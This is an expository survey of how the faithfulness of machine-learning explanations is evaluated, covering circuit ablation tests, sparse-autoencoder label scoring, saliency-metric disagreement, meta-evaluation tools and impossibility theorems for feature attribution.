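*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a circuit in two ways. The first test keeps the circuit and ablates the rest of the model, and the second ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it. These tests resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for words in a text.

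### Why one circuit gets many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a tester has to make, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same ones. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87 per cent of the gap. They overwrote whole components with average activations and kept the circuit's components only at the word positions where they were supposed to matter. Miller and colleagues varied the test:

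| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Overwrite connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that give the right name second | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

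Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent. Others gave scores below 0, which means that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one. The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit had a median score well over 100 per cent.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125. Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be near 100 per cent even if the circuit matches the model on few sentences.

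The replacement determines what the circuit has to do. Zeros remove everything a component contributes, while activations from similar sentences keep whatever those sentences have in common, such as the information that a name should come next. With zeros, the circuit must produce that information itself as well as identify the right name. With activations from similar sentences, it only has to identify the right name.

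Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement values matters even for a circuit whose workings are known. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a written program, that reports the proportion of x's among the symbols so far. One of its connections carries only each symbol's position. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing this connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, while replacing them with zeros destroys the information. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic circuit-finding methods, which used activations from another input, were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues excluded the connection from the correct circuit, all three methods found it perfectly.

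They conclude that researchers should choose the replacement to fit the task they want to explain, and report it. That makes a score interpretable, but it doesn't guarantee that the better circuit gets the better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to make alternatives of the same size, then checked whether the circuits that behaved better on new inputs got better faithfulness scores. On IOI, a worse edited circuit got a better score than the reference in 33.9 per cent of comparisons with average activations and 3.9 per cent with zeros. On another task, which compared pairs of edited circuits, zeros were the least reliable replacement. The worse circuit got the better score 18.2 per cent of the time with zeros, 9.9 per cent with averages and 4.5 per cent with activations from other inputs.

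A high score can also come from components that do little. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training data, compared its circuits with a control set of attention heads that had almost no measured effect. In one Llama model, keeping only the control heads and replacing the rest with zeros gave the highest faithfulness on several languages. Yet removing the control heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the work, or that zeroing the rest removed interfering heads. These results are a good reason to also run the reverse test, which removes the components and measures the damage.

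Duplication can also cause the opposite problem. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the main ones fail, and ablating one head at a time tends to miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backups for IOI. Ranking heads by their individual effects gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.603 when ablated values were replaced with zeros and 0.753 when they were replaced with averages. The paper's method, which accounts for what else has been ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with four different replacements.

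### Several circuits for one network

A circuit can pass perfectly and still have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
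- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. An explanation of the network should identify the steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, or about 45,500 readings in total.

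They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. The disagreement between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different computations and both passed the strictest test in common use.

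The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number, though the effect was no longer significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

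Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks. Language models perform many tasks at once, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but there is evidence of rivals in them too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of the problem, in which two circuits both reproduce the model's performance on a task but share few connections. If a model uses parallel routes, both circuits can be correct, but it would be a mistake to present either as the whole mechanism.

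The usual way of finding circuits encourages that mistake because it averages each connection's importance over all of a task's examples and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the method assumes a single mechanism without testing for one, so it can't reveal when the model handles some examples differently.

Results can also change when researchers paraphrase the examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay stable under such changes. Such guarantees would make results easier to reproduce, but a procedure could return the same one of the 85 XOR circuits every time and still give no reason to prefer it to the other 84.

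Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough for someone who wants to know how the network works, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, which includes giving a causal reason for leaving components out.

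### Scoring the labels on features

Single neurons are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by approximating a layer's activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and zⱼ is how active unit j is. Training rewards a close approximation with few active units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 units, with between 80 and 320 active at once, in one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

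There are too many units to label by hand, so researchers use language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each neuron in GPT-2 and then predict the neuron's activity from the label alone. Each label's score depends on how well the predicted activity matches the real activity. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly.

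Later versions ask for a simpler prediction. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested 200 units from each autoencoder:

1. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate the unit and writes a label.
2. A separate copy of the model reads the label and 100 new passages, half of which activate the unit.
3. It predicts which passages do.
4. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

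EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The score depends on which passages the test uses, because a label can fit a unit's strongest responses but miss the weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when the test used only random passages than when it also included those that activated a unit most strongly, although its features still scored higher than the alternatives.

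*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the GPT-4 labels, requiring a neuron to respond to all the text its label covers and to nothing else. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. The paper also proposes changing a neuron's activity to see whether this changes how the model handles the concept in the label. This matters because a label can predict perfectly when a neuron is active even if the model never uses that neuron.

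The way a test's items are constructed can also reveal the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested rules that predict the answers from this construction alone, ignoring the labels. One rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on stored data from an existing pipeline, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A high score on such data is therefore little evidence of a label's quality. The paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, since a flaw that raises every score may leave their order unchanged.

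### Features of an untrained transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomisation test from attribution maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of the same models with random weights. They then labelled and scored 100 units from each autoencoder.

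For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control used the trained model but replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Those scores were close to chance, so the test can give a bad result.

The examples show how an untrained model can do so well. One of its units responded to the word "papers". A random network still receives the same numbers whenever a given word appears, so some direction in its activations can correspond to that word, and a label naming the word will predict the unit's activity. In the trained model, by contrast, one unit responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

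Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each unit's activity spread across different words. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, the spread was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The autoencoders had therefore found different kinds of features in the trained and random models, but the average label score did not reflect this difference.

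The result shows that a high average score is not evidence that a feature comes from anything the model learned. This depends on the model's size, since random versions of the smaller Pythia models had relatively low scores. The labels for the random models may still be true, because "the word papers" may accurately describe what activates a unit. The result also does not show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming this.

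Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In their most successful version, each direction dⱼ had to stay close to a random starting point. This version had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and worked about as well for editing facts in the model.

"Close" was a fairly loose limit, however, because the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. When they instead froze the part that decides when each unit is active, only about 30 per cent of the units had label scores above 0.7. The standard measures can therefore detect severe damage to an autoencoder, but not whether its directions have moved far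 from random ones.

Some newer measures better distinguish trained autoencoders from random controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for images with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching units to human-annotated concepts were much lower for both controls, while a common score for whether each unit responds to a single concept hardly changed. But matching units to human annotations relies on the same assumption as localisation tests, that the model uses the same concepts as people.

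Researchers still use label scores as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a new kind of language model designed to have few active neurons, and 0.667 for those in an ordinary model of the same width. This comparison is a useful control because it suggests that the gain does not come from size alone. Given Heap and colleagues' result, an untrained version of the new model would also be a useful control.

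### Benchmarks with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost exclusively the common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least if real activations are built this way.

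*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for circuits and features. Part of it uses a model trained to perform indirect object identification (IOI) with a known circuit, so testers can check whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. For ordinary models, it measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and averages the scores' distance from 1. The table compares some methods on the two tests.

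| Method for finding the circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) | Known circuit, area under ROC curve (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Overwrite each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate that effect from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Estimate it with integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

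Overwriting each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, although it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method is slow, so they may have used too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are ablated together. The results show that a method's success on GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether it will find the right connections in other models, but they don't prove that the faithfulness score is wrong, because the two columns come from different models.

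MIB also scores how well circuits perform the task, but this score doesn't measure how closely they resemble the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method's circuits for Gemma-2 scored 3.20 on IOI, averaged over circuit sizes. These circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. That counts as a success on this score, although a circuit that explained the model exactly would score about 1.

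For features, MIB tests whether part of a model's activations holds a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The tester copies that part from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If that part holds only the carried digit, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma-2 gave the expected answer, averaged over layers and types of test.

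| Where the tester looked for the variable | Answer to a science question | Answer to a question about colours | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task (DAS) | 88 | 95 | 31 |
| Plain neurons | 82 | 84 | 33 |
| Autoencoder features | 70 | 73 | 32 |

DAS had an advantage because it learned its directions from the variable being tested. The comparison with plain neurons is fairer because the researchers selected neurons and autoencoder features by the same procedure. The features did no better than the neurons, but they may still represent other things that the model uses and the researchers did not think to test.

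Arad and colleagues ran a competition on the benchmark. Only three teams entered methods for finding circuits, eight in total, and one team entered two for finding variables. The circuit methods improved on earlier results, but which one was best depended on the score used. The variable methods improved on DAS, and one of them used a flexible non-linear function. Such a function can construct a variable that the model does not have, so Arad and colleagues call for further controls before anyone treats the method's success as a discovery about the model.

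Once researchers have found the right components, they still need to work out what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 descriptions of individual components. Their system proposes a description, tests it by intervening on the component and revises it. It recovered useful descriptions with all four language models they tried, but no model was best throughout. They also applied it to an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

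### Usefulness against a simple baseline

Researchers can also test whether an internal explanation helps with a practical task more than a simpler method does. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on such tasks. These tests don't require knowing the model's true features, but they do need a strong enough baseline. In one common test, researchers pick the autoencoder unit that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measure how accurately it classifies new reviews. Random guessing scores 0.50. Averaged over several such tasks, Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder scored 0.70, but so did their autoencoder with completely random directions. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

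## Comparing the tests: what passes them and why they disagree

Each of the eight tests depends on a premise, and on each of them something that doesn't explain the model can do well.

| Test | Hidden premise | What can do well without explaining the model | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing a part shows how much it matters | An edge detector, if the lowest-ranked pixels go first | Replacing those parts in that way changes the output |
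| Removal and retraining | A new model needs what the old one used | A solid rectangle in a random place | The remaining parts hold less information about the label |
| Localisation | The model relies on the object a person outlined | A point at the centre of the picture | The map marks the place a person would mark |
| Randomisation | A different model needs a different explanation | Random noise generated from the weights | The explanation depends on the weights |
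| Planted answer | The model uses the planted feature and nothing else | A method that marks any printed tag, used or not | The method can find that kind of cue in that kind of model |
| Prediction by people | Whoever can predict a model understands it | An explanation that gives away the output | People learned something about the model's behaviour |
| Stated reasons | True reasons name every influence, and the answer depends on them | Reasons made up for an answer already chosen | The text affects the answer, or names one known influence |
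| Internal parts | Parts that reproduce the output are the mechanism | One of many rival circuits | Those parts are enough to produce the output |

Some of these conclusions concern the model, and others concern the data or the people who read the explanation. A method can therefore pass one test and fail another without contradiction. Disagreement is a bigger problem when researchers use several tests to measure faithfulness on the same model. This happens often with ablation tests.

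### Opposite verdicts on one text

Suppose a classifier gives the film review "good, not bad" a probability of 0.9 of being positive. When a tester removes words, the probability changes as follows:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| good, not bad | 0.90 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.50 |
| not bad | 0.85 |
| good bad | 0.40 |

One explanation highlights "good" and another highlights "not". Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted word is kept, so lower is better. It is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for "good" and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for "not". Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted word is removed, so higher is better. It is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 for "good" and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for "not". "Good" is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness.

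Both scores are correct. "Good" is enough to make the model predict a positive review, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because "not bad" is also praise. "Not" means little on its own, but removing it makes "bad" count against the film. Highlighting a word doesn't show whether it is sufficient for the prediction or necessary for it.

To prove that such reversals can happen, Shanklin and colleagues use a single four-feature model that gives the full input a score of 20. They compare three explanations of that score. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use each explanation's two top-ranked features.

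| Importance given to the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model's behavior isn't unusual.

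### How much the tests disagree in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured the disagreement on one CIFAR-10 network and 10,000 test images. They compared the gradient, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP), with an edge detector as a control.

When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best with the mean colour as filler, and SHAP did best with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first almost reversed the order. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

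An edge detector gives low importance to large blocks of plain colour, and painting those blocks with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Painting every pixel along an edge with the mean colour changes only the edge's contrast and leaves it visible. The score therefore depends partly on how well a filler such as the mean colour hides different kinds of content.

Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than random ordering, partly because they produce negative scores, so the pixels that counted most against the class came first. Both methods did better than random on the 1,600 pictures about which the network was less confident.

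Tomsett and colleagues then calculated how strongly the scores from different tests correlated across the pictures. The "single-pixel test" below changes one pixel at a time and checks whether the output changes most for the pixels with the highest attributions.

| Tests compared | Lowest correlation for any method | Highest correlation for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first: mean colour and random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |
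| Most important first and least important first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Most important first and single-pixel test | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Least important first and single-pixel test | −0.22 | −0.09 |

A low score is good when the least important pixels are removed first, so a positive correlation can mean disagreement between the two orders. If the correlations use the raw scores, SHAP's 0.77 in the second row indicates disagreement. Its maps would tend to do well in one order on the same pictures where they did badly in the other. This may be because the model quickly stops predicting the original class for some pictures, whichever pixels are removed first.

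The tests also ranked the methods differently from one picture to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was steadier than those of the real methods. A method with the best average over 10,000 pictures may therefore not give the best map for the individual picture a user usually cares about. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong.

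A much larger comparison found more agreement. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They used eight datasets and correlated the rankings that the metrics produced:

- AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics were strongly correlated with each other.
- Sensitivity-N, which removes random groups of features, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics.
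- Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity had no correlation with the rest.
- Three measures of how simple an explanation is had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 with each other, although calculating them doesn't involve the model at all.

Monotonicity and Infidelity disagreed with the other tests because of how they score explanations, not because they measure a different kind of faithfulness. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because even slight noise in the output counts as a failure. Infidelity gave nearly all the methods almost the same score. Saifullah and colleagues therefore consider both unsuitable for this setting.

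AOPC and sufficiency agreed strongly, which shows that two tests can agree on average even if they give opposite results on a text like "good, not bad". Their agreement is weaker evidence that either test is right, because both replaced the same groups of features with the same values, and any fault in that procedure would affect both. Occlusion, which the study calls the most faithful method overall, also replaces parts of the input and records the output.

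The choice of replacement may also have helped. Saifullah and colleagues tried several replacements for each kind of input and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least, reasoning that a larger drop probably came from unfamiliar input. This should reduce distribution shift, but it could also favour a replacement that hides less of the input.

Some disagreement is expected because the metrics measure different properties. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used eight metrics to judge explanations of why a model is uncertain. The metrics covered faithfulness, repeatability, stability, simplicity, and whether the explanation changes when the researchers make the model less certain. An explanation can be simple and stable without being faithful, so their conclusion that no single metric is enough would hold even if every metric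 worked perfectly.

### Checking the tests themselves

One possible reason the tests disagree is that faithfulness is a single property and they measure it badly. If so, researchers need to find out which tests to trust, because the choice of test can change how explanation methods rank. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared three methods on a network that classifies digits pasted onto photographs. The gradient came first on one faithfulness test and last on another.

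Hedström and colleagues argue that nobody can check directly whether a test measures what it claims to. A test's score depends on an explanation, and if the right explanation is unknown, so is the right score. Researchers can still check whether a test is reliable. Their software, MetaQuantus, does this in three steps:

1. Change the picture or the network's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same. The test's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should hardly change.
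2. Change the picture or the weights so much that the network predicts a different class. The scores should now change clearly and get worse.
3. Average the results into one number from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

The results for some of the tests on ImageNet were:

| Test | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a deletion test) | 0.70 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 |
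| Pointing game | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 |

When Hedström and colleagues badly disrupted the network's weights, the pointing game score got worse in only 2.6 per cent of cases, which is too few. This fits the success of always pointing at the centre of the picture, since even a badly disrupted network's map can hit a large object there.

None of the tests scored near 1, but their scores are better than they look on this scale. A quarter of the score is an average p-value, which measures how compatible a test's results before and after slight noise are with there being no real difference. If the noise moves the results up and down purely at random, the p-value averages about 0.5, so a test that was perfect in every other respect would score only about 0.88.

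A high score on a reliability check wouldn't prove that a test measures faithfulness, either, though such checks can expose bad tests. For example, a test could ignore the explanation and return the network's probability for the class it first predicted. Slight noise would hardly change this number and severe disruption would lower it, so MetaQuantus would give the test a high score.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tried combining many rankings instead. They ran deletion tests on eight explanation methods in 26 settings, using six networks, four image collections and both orders of removal. They counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong.

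| What changed between two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The image collection | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

ROAD, which fills gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, did no better. It produced no strong correlations among the four settings tested, though the rankings stayed nearly the same between the later stages of a single network's training.

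To combine the rankings, Duan and colleagues calculate P, the share of settings in which one method beats another, and convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). They give each method a score so that the differences between scores match these log-odds. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, a gap that corresponds to Gradient × input winning in about 56 per cent of settings. Deconvolution came last with −3.97.

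Combining rankings cancels out errors that vary from setting to setting, but not errors that deletion causes in every setting. Some of the variation in rankings may also be real, because a method can suit one network better than another, as Integrated Gradients did with Hao's hand-built networks. An average over 26 settings could hide which method works for the particular network an engineer wants to explain.

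A more modest remedy is better reporting. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a form for researchers to fill in when they introduce a metric. On it, they state what the metric assumes, when it fails, how a method could score well without being better, and what to do if another metric gives a conflicting result. In their example card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that a method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. If deletion and insertion conflict, they recommend trusting deletion when users need to know which features the model can't do without.

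The example card also shows how easy these scores are to misread. It describes a high area under the deletion curve as good, although a lower area is better, and the form has no field for stating whether higher or lower scores are better. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that their form doesn't settle which properties explanations should have. However, it would make hidden assumptions easier to find and dispute.

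### Choosing a test by its purpose

The other diagnosis is that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of words or importance scores doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model, so the tester has to decide, and different tests are based on different decisions.

They break each test into three components: the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original, the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way of combining the results. In their notation,

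Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and s is the model's score. Each comparison ω comes from the distribution ν, the rule ℓ assesses the model's response, and A combines the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form, including these five:

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the chosen words | The score falls | Single comparison |
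| Sufficiency | The chosen words alone | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| AOPC | The image with more and more top-ranked squares replaced | The score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | The score changes as the attributions predict | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | The score falls more for groups with more attribution | Correlation |

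On this view, the choice between "good" and "not" depends on whether the reader wants to know what was enough for the prediction or what the prediction needed. Better measurement can't settle that choice, because sufficiency already measures the first exactly and comprehensiveness the second.

The argument doesn't cover all eight kinds of test, since Shanklin and colleagues leave out those that change the model itself, such as ROAR. They also accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, may be either a decision about what to measure or a source of error in measuring it. Both diagnoses can therefore be right about different cases. A metric that gives nearly every method the same score, as infidelity did in *DocXEval*, is not working in that setting.

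The main example is the US credit-denial notice. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure, based on Shapley values, that compares an applicant with a reference profile the lender would approve. It divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure.

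One choice is the reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrate the method with a profile at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues think an applicant who would only just be approved suits the notice better, because its purpose is to show where the rejected applicant fell short of approval. One of the official examples also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. If the reference profile is much stronger, the notice might name a factor that wouldn't have stopped a borderline applicant.

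The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default on a log-odds scale, where higher is worse. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, so short history and heavy use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons then names late payments and inquiries.

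But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Other rules for choosing two reasons lead to different notices:

| Rule | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments and inquiries |
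| Largest improvement from correcting each factor alone | Credit history and credit use |
| Largest improvement from correcting both factors | Late payments, with either credit history or credit use |

The second rule suits someone looking for a single error that lost them the loan. It is less useful to someone planning to fix two things, because fixing both credit history and credit use removes only 4 points, while fixing late payments and either of those removes 7. The second rule also misses both problems when either alone would have added the penalty.

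Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice gives good grounds for choosing the reference profile but does not settle how to treat joint effects. This limits their approach, because if the purpose allows several rules for joint effects, a lender could choose the one that produces the least awkward reasons. It therefore matters that someone fixes and justifies the rule before seeing the reasons it produces.

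### Whether written axioms do better

Axioms at least make their requirements explicit, but useless explanations can satisfy them too. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a map that assigns the same importance to every pixel. This map satisfies three proposed axioms because its importances can add up to the output, they change smoothly with the input, and they are identical for any two networks that compute the same function.

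In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more damaging result about methods that are both complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness still requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, but here the baseline can be a set of inputs whose outputs are averaged. Their version of linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, and requires each feature to get the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

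The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ from its present value. For example, would a higher income raise or lower an applicant's score? The user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the chance of a right answer when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

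specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

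Two models with one feature each show why the theorem holds. The feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 10. In the first model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 10, and keeps rising after that. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 8, then falls by 0.5 per unit, so it is also 1 when the feature is 10. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, yet raising the feature from 10 to 11 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. For the same reason, an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

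Integrated Gradients and SHAP explain the difference from a baseline, so expecting them to describe small changes could seem unfair, but people do use them in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing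 on the images. The image result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the predictions concerned single pixels and people usually read a map for whole regions.

The plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, provided the model has a gradient at that input. Yet it fails completeness, as well as the sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. A method that fails these axioms can therefore answer a question that a method satisfying them can't.

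*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that axioms can also conflict with each other. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking always places one feature above the other. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, so it can't be stable, which would require the same ranking for both. The only way to keep both properties is to leave the two features unranked. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

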